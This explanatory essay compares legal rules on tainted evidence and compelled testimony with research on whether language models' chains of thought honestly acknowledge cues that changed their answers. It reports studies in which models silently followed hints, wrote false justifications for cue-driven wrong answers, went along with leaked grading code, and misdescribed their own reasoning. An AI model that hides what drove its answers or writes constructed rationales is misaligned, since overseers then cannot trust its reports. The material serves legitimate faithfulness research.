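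Even a team shielded from what an illegal search found may depend on that search, because someone has to assign the team its case. Suppose a police chief learns from an illegal search that a house is full of drugs, and tells new detectives only that the house is worth a look. The detectives could do everything properly and still be there because of the illegal search. Whoever decides to start the second investigation therefore has to be shielded too.

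### Testimony the government has compelled

Courts demand more proof when the government has forced someone to testify. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The government can overcome a refusal to testify by granting immunity. Under the federal statute, the government can still prosecute the witness later, but it can't use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against him.

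In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that barring the use of compelled testimony, and of evidence derived from it, protects witnesses enough because the prosecution bears the burden of proof. A defendant need only show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the prosecution. The government must then prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". It must show where the evidence came from, not merely rebut signs of taint.

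Marshall also dissented in *Kastigar*, 16 years before *Murray*, and made a similar complaint that only the government can trace how information moved through its investigation, so a defendant with no evidence of his own will lose to the government's "mere assertion". He added that an investigation may involve hundreds of employees, and even an honest prosecutor can't be certain that none of them used the testimony as a lead.

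He thought immunity called for a stricter test than an unlawful search did. The police often search in haste, and a court can only deal with the consequences. A prosecutor who grants immunity has time to consider whether the testimony is worth the risk to a later case.

The best-known application of *Kastigar* is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990). In July 1987 North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, testified to Congress for six days under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran and the diversion of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. His testimony was televised live. A jury later convicted him of three offences, and the appeals court set aside all three convictions.

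The trial judge had found that the prosecutor knew about every important witness before North received immunity. The appeals court said this finding covered only the witnesses' identities. The judge had not established whether North's testimony had shaped what they said, and many of them had watched it, read it or helped colleagues study it. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, had testified to Congress before North did. He then asked to come back, revised his account in response to North's, and remembered things he hadn't mentioned the first time. He was later a key prosecution witness at the trial.

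The prosecution had told grand jury witnesses to leave out anything they had learned from North. The appeals court didn't think the witnesses could do that reliably, because people can't always tell where they first learned something. A judge reading the transcript couldn't pick out those answers either, unless the witness mentioned North as the source.

The trial judge also thought it didn't matter whether North's testimony refreshed a witness's memory, as long as the witness told the truth. The appeals court replied that *Kastigar* is about use, not truth. It imagined a witness who has completely forgotten the events, listens to the defendant's compelled testimony from the gallery, and then takes the stand to describe them. Everything he says may be true, and by then he may really remember it. But the prosecution has his evidence only because it made the defendant talk. Similarly, a model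 can produce a correct derivation only because it was given a cue.

The court ordered the trial judge to go through the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, "line-by-line and item-by-item". The standard of proof was only a preponderance of the evidence, but the burden was heavy because the prosecution had to show that neither the witnesses nor its own questioners had made any use of North's testimony. It could lose any item of evidence for which it failed to show this.

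In its November 1990 opinion on rehearing, the D.C. Circuit explained that a witness could be tainted even if he spoke entirely from his own knowledge. If he came forward because of what he had heard North say, the government would still benefit from North's compelled testimony. This is much like the prompting question in *Murray*, but about a witness instead of an officer.

### Eyewitnesses after a tainted line-up

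The Supreme Court had already dealt with a similar problem with memory in *United States v. Wade* (1967). A man with a strip of tape on each side of his face had robbed a bank in Texas. After Wade was indicted for the robbery and had a lawyer, the FBI put him in a line-up without telling the lawyer. Everyone in the line-up wore tape and repeated the robber's demand for money. Two bank employees picked Wade out and identified him again at trial.

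The Court held that the line-up had violated Wade's right to a lawyer. The employees could still identify him in court if they recognised him from the robbery rather than from the line-up. The Court required clear and convincing evidence that the courtroom identification had an independent origin, a higher standard than it later set in *Nix*. It worried that a witness who has picked someone out is unlikely to take it back.

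It sent the case back to the trial court, with a list of things to consider:

- how good a chance the witness had to see the crime;
- whether the witness's description before the line-up differed from how the defendant really looked;
- whether the witness had already identified someone else, or had picked out the defendant's photograph;
- whether the witness had previously failed to identify the defendant;
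- how long after the crime the line-up took place;
- how the police conducted the line-up.

These factors aren't equally informative. A good view of the robber shows only that the employee could have remembered his face without help. An accurate description she gave the police the same afternoon shows that she did remember it, at least then, because the line-up hadn't happened yet. But by the time of the trial she has two memories of Wade's face. The factors let a judge estimate how well she would have done without the line-up, but even a perfect description can't show which memory she is using when she points at him.

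### How far each kind of proof goes

A record made before exposure is the strongest evidence in all these cases, since the exposure cannot have influenced it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps to Avoid Taint*, an archived page from a manual for federal prosecutors, advises writing a signed and dated memorandum before a witness gives immunized testimony. The memorandum should list the evidence the prosecutor already has against the witness, with its dates and sources. The office should then keep the testimony secure, document who has access to it, and log the date and source of any evidence that arrives later.

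Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who prosecuted North, did something similar with his witnesses. *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*, a chapter of his office's final report, describes how the office recorded their statements before any immunized testimony became public. Lawyers call this "canning." The D.C. Circuit's first opinion seemed to say that the prosecution could use an exposed witness only for what it had canned. On rehearing, the court said that canning was just one way to meet the burden, though the prosecution might find that "extremely difficult" without it.

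Canning shows that a witness knew something by a certain date, but covers only what somebody thought to ask at the time. It also doesn't show why the witness later agreed to testify, or why the prosecutor decided to bring the case. A warrant application is more useful here because it records a decision. If the agents in *Murray* had begun one before they broke in, it would have been good evidence that seeing the bales hadn't prompted them to seek a warrant.

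Shielding people from compelled testimony works only if it covers everyone whose evidence matters. Walsh's staff tried to avoid North's testimony and recorded any accidental exposure. The appeals court accepted that the prosecutors hadn't used it, but these precautions didn't shield the witnesses. Walsh argued that if the prosecutors were untainted, their evidence must be independent. The judges called this the "Look ma, no hands" interpretation, because it would let a witness's own lawyer coach him from the compelled testimony while the prosecutor chose to ignore it.

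The Second Circuit's *United States v. Allen* (2017) shows how a careful separation can fail. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti had worked in London for Rabobank, a Dutch bank. American prosecutors accused them of manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' estimates of their borrowing costs. A British regulator had compelled both men to testify. The two countries had agreed to keep a "wall" between their investigations, and the Americans were to interview witnesses before the British. But the regulator then opened a case against one of the men's colleagues, Paul Robson, and sent him their testimony as part of the evidence against him. Robson underlined passages and took about five pages of notes. The regulator dropped its case, the Americans charged Robson, and he became an important prosecution witness.

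Courts disagree about whether prosecutors must avoid a defendant's compelled testimony. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. R. Michael Crowson* (1987), the trial judge had let an exposed prosecution team stay on the case, although the department's manual recommended using a lawyer who didn't know what the defendant had said. The Eighth Circuit had been stricter in an earlier case, because it doubted that a prosecutor who had read three volumes of testimony could put it out of his mind. The D.C. Circuit left the question open in *North*. A prosecutor might use compelled testimony to plan a cross-examination or decide whom to charge, without any of it appearing in the evidence. That kind of influence is very hard to trace afterwards, so keeping the prosecutor away from the testimony may be the only practical safeguard.

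Comparing a witness's evidence with earlier statements can reveal a change that needs explaining. In his interview with the British regulator, Robson denied any improper conduct at the bank. After reading Allen's and Conti's testimony, he told the Americans that both men took part in the manipulation. He was also the only source for the claim that Allen had instructed others to do it. According to Skadden (2017), a law firm, the trial judge accepted that Robson's years at Rabobank gave him another source for what he said.

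The Second Circuit reversed the convictions and dismissed the indictment. It held that the prosecution must at least prove that reading the testimony didn't "shape, alter, or affect" an exposed witness's evidence. When the witness has also materially changed his story, a general denial that the testimony influenced him isn't enough. This seems right. Robson could have known these things from experience, without reading the transcripts, but he had the same experience when he denied everything. His change of story doesn't prove that the transcripts influenced him, either, because a guilty man has an obvious reason to lie in his first interview and to tell the truth once he is negotiating a deal.

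A consistent story is better for the prosecution, but even if Robson had accused Allen from the start, reading the transcripts might have made him more confident or supplied him with details. People can also repeat a false story consistently.

Item-by-item tracing can help the prosecution as well as the defence. In one case, security guards were charged with voluntary manslaughter over a shooting in Baghdad. The main grand jury witnesses had read news reports that may have tainted parts of their testimony, so the government took a redacted case to a second grand jury. The trial judge still dismissed the charges. The D.C. Circuit (2011) reversed his decision, partly because he had thrown out whole blocks of testimony when only some of their contents might have been tainted.

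Tracing evidence to an independent source is slow and requires that such a source exist, but prosecutors can sometimes do it. In *United States v. Romano* (1978), the trial judge held a three-day hearing and found that the government's evidence was completely independent of the defendant's immunized testimony to the Senate. Walsh, however, dropped the case against North because he thought the hearing the court wanted would be very difficult and enormously burdensome. Chief Judge Patricia Wald had predicted something like this in her dissent. She also noted that North's lawyers hadn't identified any tainted testimony, although *Kastigar* didn't require them to.

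The trial of John Poindexter, North's former superior, came closer to what the appeals court wanted. Walsh's report says the trial judge compared the proposed testimony with what witnesses had said before Poindexter testified to Congress. Most of the witnesses had already given their whole account, and most of the others would testify about subjects Poindexter hadn't mentioned. That left five, whom the judge called to a hearing. One was North, who said he could no longer separate what he remembered from what he had heard Poindexter say. The judge decided North was lying to protect Poindexter, and let him testify at the trial.

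In *United States v. Poindexter* (1991), the D.C. Circuit reversed all the convictions because the prosecution hadn't met its burden. The court wouldn't treat the finding that North had lied about his memory as proof that his memory was untainted. Chief Judge Abner Mikva objected that this would reward "a well timed case of amnesia". To guard against hostile witnesses, the judges in *North* had already suggested recording their accounts first.

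Mikva's objection is serious when a witness is pretending. But the majority's standard also covered honest witnesses, because the prosecution had to rule out any influence on their thinking, including influence for which they couldn't "consciously account". An honest witness can't testify about an influence he was unaware of, so his assurance that there wasn't one is weak evidence.

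## Would the model have reached the same answer without the cue?

Researchers ask a model the same question with the cue and without it, in separate runs, and compare the answers. This is easy because a fresh run keeps nothing from the last one, whereas nobody can make a witness forget what he has heard and then question him again.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used this paired-prompt design on three small open models and thousands of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question once with no cue, then once per option with a cue pointing to that option. The cue was an expert's opinion, a tag marking the option as correct, or an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have already given that answer. They then classified the responses as cue-driven, coinciding or resisting.

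The cue points to each option in turn, so in one version of every question it agrees with the answer the model gives without a cue. Researchers can compare the answers that coincide with the cue in this way with the cue-driven ones. The design also helps show whether the content of the cue matters. Any extra line might change the answer when the model only slightly favors one option, but the new answer would then often be an option the cue hadn't mentioned. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that such changes were uncommon.

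The planted earlier answer produced the most cue-driven responses, and the tag produced the fewest. The models followed the cue least often on algebra problems and much more often on common-sense questions, where there is usually no calculation to contradict it.

### Why one run of each isn't enough

Mirtaheri and Belkin ran their models without randomness. People usually leave some in, and then two runs can differ by luck.

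Suppose a model answers B half the time, and a cue pointing to B has no effect. If you run the model once without the cue and once with it, there is a 25% chance that it will give some other answer the first time and B the second. You would then wrongly label the answer cue-driven.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. It counted a cue as having influenced a model if the model changed its answer to the one the cue pointed to. This happened 10,276 times, in about 29% of the runs with a cue. If the models' answers were sampled with some randomness, a few of those changes would have happened without the cue.

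Researchers can correct the total for chance, because random changes happen in both directions. In the example, the model switches away from B as often as it switches to B, so subtracting one count from the other gives the correct net effect of zero. But the subtraction doesn't show which individual changes were due to chance.

Researchers can also choose questions on which a model is unlikely to reach the cue's answer by luck. *CRoS* (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, added cues pointing to wrong answers, and made the questions open-ended so that the model couldn't land on the cue's answer by picking one of four options. If the model then gives the cue's wrong answer, it very probably got it from the cue. But this design leaves out correct cues, such as the user's guess in the algebra problem, and those are the hardest to catch by reading the model's reasoning.

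### Measuring the two rates

A more general solution is to run the prompt many times with the cue and many times without it. Let p0 be the share of runs without the cue that end in the answer the cue suggests, and p1 the same share for runs with the cue. Both rates are specific to a particular model, question and cue.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured these rates for three small models on 800 questions each. Each cue was a line saying that either a professor, the user's friend, or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. They ran two of the models 500 times per question in each condition, or 1.6 million runs per model.

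On average, a cue multiplied the odds of its answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had rarely or often given that answer without the cue, as long as p0 was between 0.1 and 0.9. An answer that a model gives 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds by about 11. The friend's opinion had nearly the same effect, and the professor's had a larger one.

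Some of this can't be reasonable deference to a source. Guo and colleagues told two of the models that the suggestion came from a predictor that was right 25% of the time on four-option questions, no better than guessing. Both models still moved towards its answer, even when the prompt described the predictor as never right.

The factor also varies a lot between questions. For Qwen, it was about 3 on a question one standard deviation below the average and about 37 on one a standard deviation above, although counting error accounts for part of that spread. A researcher who wants to know p1 for a particular question therefore has to measure it, which takes many runs. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 500 runs. Guo and colleagues couldn't run large models that many times, so the pattern may not hold for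 those models.

### How many answers the cue accounts for

Suppose p0 is 0.2 and p1 is 0.8, and in one response the model had the cue and gave its answer. How likely is it that the model would have answered differently without the cue?

Suppose a model gives the cue's answer in 80 of 100 runs with the cue, and would have given it in 20 of those same 100 runs without the cue. Then at most 20 of the 80 would have reached that answer anyway, so the cue accounts for at least 60 of them, or 75%.

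The cue may account for more than that, because it could also have led the model away from the answer in some runs. The 20 runs that succeed without the cue might all be paired with the 20 that fail with it. In that case, none of the 80 would have reached the answer without the cue, so the cue accounts for all of them. The true share of the 80 due to the cue is therefore between 75% and 100%.

Now suppose p0 is 0.6 and p1 is 0.9. At most 60 of the 90 runs that reach the answer with the cue would have reached it anyway, so the cue accounts for at least 30 of them, or 33%. Only 10 runs with the cue fail, so at most 10 of the 60 successes without the cue can be paired with failures. The other 50 must be paired with successes, so the cue accounts for at most 40 of the 90, or 44%.

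In general, the share of the cue's answers that the model owes to the cue is:

- at least (p1 − p0) / p1, or zero if p1 is smaller than p0;
- at most (1 − p0) / p1, or 100% if that comes to more than 100%.

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives these limits for causes and effects in general, and shows that narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of a trial in which 30% of people who took aspirin for a headache recovered, compared with 12% of those who didn't take it. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin was responsible is between 60% and 100%.

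The lower limit is above 50% whenever p1 is more than twice p0. Tian and Pearl note that courts deciding legal responsibility have often used the same rule, asking whether an exposure more than doubled the risk. The rule fits the "more likely than not" standard, but failing the test doesn't prove the opposite. If p0 is 0.3 and p1 is 0.5, the range is 40% to 100%, so the true value could be above or below 50%.

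A cue of constant strength can account for most of a model's answers on one question and hardly any on another. The table shows this for a cue that multiplies the odds by 11, as the dog's opinion did on average for Qwen.

| p0 | p1 | Share the cue accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 82% to 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 45% to 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% to 10% |

In the last row the model nearly always agrees with the cue, but it would usually have given that answer anyway.

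### What the limits assume

The calculation assumes that the runs with and without the cue differ only in the cue. This is true when a researcher adds the cue, but may not be in ordinary chat logs, since users probably offer guesses more often on some kinds of question than on others. Dawid and colleagues make a similar point about Ann. Someone who sees her take an aspirin can infer that her headache is bad and that she may therefore be less likely to recover than the average person in the trial.

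The rates also have to be measured on the question at hand. Suppose a model gives the cue's answer to one question 80% of the time with the cue and never without it, and gives the cue's answer to a second question 80% of the time either way. Pooling the two questions gives a p0 of 0.4, a p1 of 0.8 and a range of 50% to 75%. But the cue accounts for all of these answers on the first question and at most 25% of them on the second.

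The lower limit is the exact share if the cue never turns the model away from the answer it suggests, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. This seems safer for a friendly suggestion than for a cue that makes the model suspicious. When Guo and colleagues attributed the suggestion to a malicious actor, the models sometimes rejected it for that reason, although on average they still moved slightly towards it. A p1 smaller than p0 would refute monotonicity. Dawid and colleagues point out that data can't confirm it, because nobody ever observes the same case both with and without the cause.

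A harder problem with the imaginary pairs of runs is that a model may choose its words partly at random. What it would have written without the cue then depends on what we assume about the random draws.

One option is to imagine the model making fresh random choices in a run without the cue. The chance that it would have answered differently is then 1 − p0, which is 80% in the first worked example and 40% in the second. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes models like this, in which random noise operates independently in the real and imagined worlds. But this approach gives strange results when the cue has no effect. If p0 and p1 are both 0.6, a fresh run without the cue will give a different answer 40% of the time, and the approach attributes that difference to the cue even though it is due to chance.

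The other option is to keep the same random numbers and change only the prompt. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds a method of inferring random numbers that could have produced an existing text. With this approach, a cue that doesn't change the model's probabilities doesn't change the text either, which seems right. But the result depends on an assumption about how random numbers turn into words, and two procedures with identical probabilities can give different answers for the prompt without the cue. Also, once the two texts differ by a few words, the remaining random numbers apply to different sentences, so over a long chain of thought they may not be much better than fresh ones.

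Dawid and Musio say that choosing what to hold fixed is "a matter of imagination rather than science", and should depend on the problem. The justices in *Murray* disagreed about a similar choice: whether to imagine that the officers had never gone in, or that they had gone in and found nothing. Keeping the same random numbers when the cue is removed seems closer to what people mean when they ask whether the cue made the difference. Researchers usually just run the model again, which uses new random numbers.

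### Running the algebra problems again

Angdembay and colleagues checked how far chance could explain their own examples. They had started with problems that a model got wrong, added a cue pointing to the right answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the cue. This gave them 185 cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 70 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

Choosing problems that a model got wrong once is a poor way to find problems it can't solve, because this also includes ones it usually solves but happened to miss. This is why Llama solved 59% of these problems when run once more without the cue.

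That puts the average p0 for these problems at about 0.59, even though every one was labeled as a case where the cue flipped the answer. If Llama always answered correctly with the cue, the cue would account for about 41% of the switches. If it answered correctly with the cue 80% of the time on each problem, the share would be between 26% and 51%. So Llama may not have needed the cue in many of these cases, perhaps most.

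Llama failed only 25% of its problems on both of two fresh runs, and Qwen failed 29%. If Llama had the same 41% chance of failing each problem, it would have failed about 17% twice. The higher figure of 25% suggests that Llama nearly always solves some problems and hardly ever solves others.

The case that the cue drove the answer is much stronger for the 47 problems Llama failed both times and the 20 Qwen failed both times, but it still isn't conclusive. Counting the original attempt, the model had failed each of these problems three times, and a model that solves a problem half the time has a one in eight chance of failing it three times in a row.

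Angdembay and colleagues use their labels to claim only that the model's answer differed when the cue was present and that its reasoning didn't mention the cue. They treat it as a further inference that the model settled on the answer first and then wrote reasoning to fit.

### A tendency and a single answer

Even perfect measurements of p0 and p1 would describe only what the model tends to do. Dawid and Musio illustrate the problem with a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, but it held that the women in the two test cases couldn't show that the drug had caused their own diabetes.

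Repeated runs can show that a cue changes a model's answers, but for any one response they give only a range for the probability that the cue made the difference. If the range is 75% to 100%, the cue probably made the difference, and if it is 33% to 44%, it probably didn't. The range is the same for every response to that prompt that ends in the cue's answer, even if one works through the algebra carefully and another states the answer first and then defends it, because the calculation uses only their final answers.

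Information about the steps between cause and effect can narrow the range. Dawid and colleagues give an example with the same recovery rates as the aspirin trial, in which an intermediate step carried the whole effect. Measuring that step lowered the upper limit from 100% to 76% and left the lower limit at 60%. In a language model, the chain of thought is one of the steps between the cue and the answer.

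But knowing for certain what the model would have answered without the cue wouldn't show how it got its answer with the cue. Suppose a model solves a problem every time without help, so that p0 is 1. The upper limit on the share of answers the cue accounts for is then zero. The model could still have copied the answer from the cue whenever the cue was there. Similarly, the police in *Nix* found the girl's body through the suspect, although the volunteers would have found it anyway.

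An answer can also depend on the cue and still come from the stated reasoning. Suppose a model almost never solves a problem by itself, but when a user suggests B, it tries a second method, which works, and it answers B because of that result. Another model might take B straight from the user and write out the same derivation afterwards. Both could have a p0 near 0 and a p1 near 1, so no number of repeated runs would distinguish them.

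## Does silence about a cue show that the reasoning is constructed?

Once repeated runs have shown that a cue changes a model's answer, the next step is to check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the cue. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, the models in that study never mentioned the pattern of "(A)" answers that had biased them.

Most later experiments follow the same plan. Researchers collect cases in which adding a cue changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested, then calculate the share of the chains of thought in those cases that acknowledge the cue. This share is the verbalization rate. Many papers call it a faithfulness score, but researchers disagree about whether it measures faithfulness.

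### The 2025 experiment

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. There were six kinds of cue:

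- a person's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's;
- an earlier turn in which the model seemed to have already given that answer;
- a visual pattern that marked the answer;
- tags made to look like the question's metadata, with the answer inside;
- a piece of grading code that revealed the expected answer;
- a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer.

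Some of the cues were right and some were wrong.

Some switches happen by chance, so the researchers normalized the score. They estimated how many were due to chance by looking at switches to options the cue hadn't pointed to, assuming chance switches fall evenly across the options.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, each with a cue pointing to an option the model didn't originally choose. It switches to the cue's option 30 times and to one of the two remaining options 8 times. Chance would account for about 4 of the 30 switches, and the cue for the other 26. If 10 of the 30 chains of thought mention the cue, the normalized score is 10 out of 26, or 38%, instead of 10 out of 30, or 33%.

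On average, Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of cues that included the unauthorized access message, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

Anthropic also tried to get a Claude model to mention cues more often by training it on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that it would rely more on its written reasoning. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

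In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. This is the study's clearest evidence that models produce constructed reasoning, because a model can't pick the cue's wrong answer that often by luck.

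### Thirty newer models

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card describing how it tested the model. Several cards from 2025 suggested that newer Claude models hardly used such cues any more, which would make the test uninformative. But a 2026 replication tested thirty models, including ten Claude models as well as GPT and Gemini models, and found that all of them followed cues. The Claude models did so less often than the models in the original experiment but much more often than the cards implied.

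The kind of cue matters a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong guess, but leaked grading code influenced it far more than any other wrong cue. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong cue and rarely mentioned it. The earlier GPT-5 mentioned cues fairly often.

All thirty models mentioned wrong cues more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap matters because a reader is least likely to catch constructed reasoning when the cue is right and the derivation is sound, but part of the gap comes from the test's design. Researchers can show that a right cue changed an answer only on questions the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try, as Llama did with the algebra problems. A model that solves the problem itself on the second try has no reason to mention the cue, but the test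 still counts it as silent.

The normalized score doesn't fix this, because it assumes that chance switches fall evenly across the options. A capable model's second attempts tend to land on the correct option, which is also the one that a cue to the right answer points to. The replicators therefore ran each of these questions several more times without the cue and dropped any that the model solved at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap.

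The direction of the gap is well supported, but its size is uncertain. Some of the remaining gap may come from the scoring rule, which required a chain of thought both to mention the cue and to depend on it. Dependence is hard to see when the reasoning is correct, because the model might have reached the same answer without the cue. Counting mentions alone, without dropping any questions, gave a median gap of about 21 points. Strong models also get few questions wrong, which left few right cues to test on them, and many of the newer models show only a summary of their reasoning.

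The R1 results did not replicate. R1 followed wrong cues much less often than in the original experiment, for reasons the replicators couldn't identify. It also seemed to acknowledge the cues much more often, but that depended on which model judged its chains of thought. Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgements than the original study had, while the much older Claude 3 Opus, reading the same text, found a rate close to the original 39%.

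### What counts as mentioning a cue

One of the chains of thought on which the two judges disagreed was about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, understands that she will die without it, and shows no sign of depression. R1 was asked what her doctors should do and repeatedly concluded that they should respect her refusal. But the prompt contained grading code that accepted only a different option, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. R1 wrote that it shouldn't rely on the code, then decided to go along with it and find reasons for that option. Its final response argued for a guardian on the grounds that the patient was isolated and the decision was irreversible.

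Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as an acknowledgement. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued against using the code. Opus 4.8 was surely right here, but scoring such cases is difficult because a long chain of thought can mention a cue, reject it and follow it anyway.

*Lie to Me* used a third Claude model, Sonnet 4, as its judge and got 74.8% for R1. Its cues were more explicit than the original ones and all pointed to wrong answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Across the 12 models tested, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had almost no relation to model size. The models acknowledged cues about grading systems and stolen answers nearly 80% of the time, a professor's opinion 54% of the time, and their own supposed earlier answer only 36% of the time.

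*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, tested how far that study's numbers depended on the judge by scoring the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A list of 38 search patterns for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the responses that the patterns missed raised this to 82.6%. When Sonnet 4 was used to judge whether the model had treated the cue as a reason for its answer, the figure was 69.7%.

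The totals hide much larger disagreements. For the professor's opinion, the patterns and panel together found acknowledgements in 97% of responses, and Sonnet found them in 54%. In 883 responses, the first method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in only 2. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 under one method and seventh under the other.

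Young traces most of this to responses in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question, and says it also reached B. The search patterns count such a response as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, but Sonnet doesn't because the model presents its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and concludes that the two methods measure different things.

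Sonnet's reading is better for detecting constructed reasoning. In these responses the model changed its answer to match the professor's, so its claim to have reached that answer independently is probably false. Mentioning the cue is useful to the reader, but the response also denies that the cue mattered. Similarly, if an officer admits entering the garage and then testifies that he would have sought the warrant anyway, a court wouldn't treat the admission as settling whether he would have.

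But Sonnet makes mistakes too. It accepted a vague reference to the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of a metadata tag. Nobody has checked these 10,276 responses by hand, so the true rate is unknown.

It also matters which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words associated with each cue, in 10,506 responses that followed a wrong cue:

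| Where the words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used such words in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers. Some of these matches must be accidental, because the search terms included ordinary words like "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which easily turn up in thousands of words of reasoning. But accidental matches are unlikely to explain a difference this large. Someone who reads only the answer will miss many acknowledgements in the chain of thought.

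### Asking the model afterwards

If a model doesn't mention a cue, you can ask it about the cue. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) did this with 11 models in more than 9,000 trials. The main experiment put a wrong cue in each question, either a tag marking an answer as verified or a line about a user who is usually right. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of trials. When told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, they mentioned it in 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

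After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. In 99.4% of trials with ordinary instructions, the model reported noticing the cue. Mehta concludes that the models saw the cues and deliberately left them out of their stated reasoning.

That conclusion goes too far because the 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the cue. In one of Mehta's examples, a tag wrongly expands GDP as "General Development Plan", and the model correctly answers "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. The tag didn't affect the answer, so leaving it out wasn't unfaithful.

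The other reason is that the follow-up question came in the same conversation, so the cue was still in the model's context. A model asked whether there were any hints can look back and find one, even if it paid no attention to it earlier. Its reply is new text based on the transcript, and it needn't draw on any record of how the model reached the answer.

Mehta's numbers for the cases that matter most are also hard to reconcile. In 382 cases in the main experiment, models chose the cue's wrong answer without mentioning the cue. Mehta's breakdown lists 317 of these as denials under questioning and 65 as admissions. But if models confirmed noticing the cue 99.4% of the time, there should have been only about 33 denials in the whole experiment. The question asked about both noticing and influence, so perhaps many models admitted seeing the cue but denied that it had affected them. If so, the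 99.4% figure is very weak evidence of whether models admit to being influenced.

Another approach is to tell models in advance to check each question for hints and report any they find, as Mehta did. The models reported the cue in every trial of the main experiment and in 85% to 90% of trials in a follow-up with more kinds of cue. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no cue, the models reported a cue in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%).

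Suppose half of all prompts contain a cue. A model that reports every real cue, but also reports a cue in 68.2% of prompts without one, will be right about 59% of the time when it reports one. If it reports only 85% of real cues, it will be right about 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These reports are evidence only that a cue exists, which the reader could check by looking at the prompt. They don't show whether the cue influenced the answer, which is harder to establish.

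The instruction seems to affect the answers too. In a separate comparison, models told to report hints chose the cue's wrong answer 53.2% of the time, up from 29.5%, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Mehta didn't match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may explain some of this. But drawing a model's attention to a cue could plausibly make it more likely to follow the cue.

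Models can also give a false account of their reasoning when there is no cue and no obvious reason to hide anything. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced its internal computation and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described only the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

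A model's account of its own reasoning is therefore weak evidence in either direction. A specific, unprompted acknowledgement of the cue is the strongest kind, especially if the model writes that it preferred another answer and changed it because of the cue, as R1 did with the insulin question. An admission made in reply to a leading question is much weaker, because models also admit to cues that aren't there. A denial is weak evidence too. Even the witnesses at North's trial, who had memories of the events to consult, couldn't reliably say which of their memories came from his testimony.

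### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have inferred too much from a model's failure to mention a cue. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models from Meta and Google. In at least 80% of the cases where a cue changed the answer, the chain of thought didn't mention the cue. They then applied two other tests to those chains of thought.

One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked the model to answer. If the answer changed, the original text had contributed to the original answer. For Llama-3.2-3B with a professor's opinion as the cue, the answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of the silent cases. For the other two models, it changed in mostly below 20%.

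In the other test, Zaman and Srivastava trained the model to forget one step of its reasoning at a time, and counted a chain of thought as faithful if forgetting any single step changed the answer. At least half of the chains they could test from Llama-3.2-3B passed, as did most of those from a larger Llama model, but a much smaller share of the Google model's chains did.
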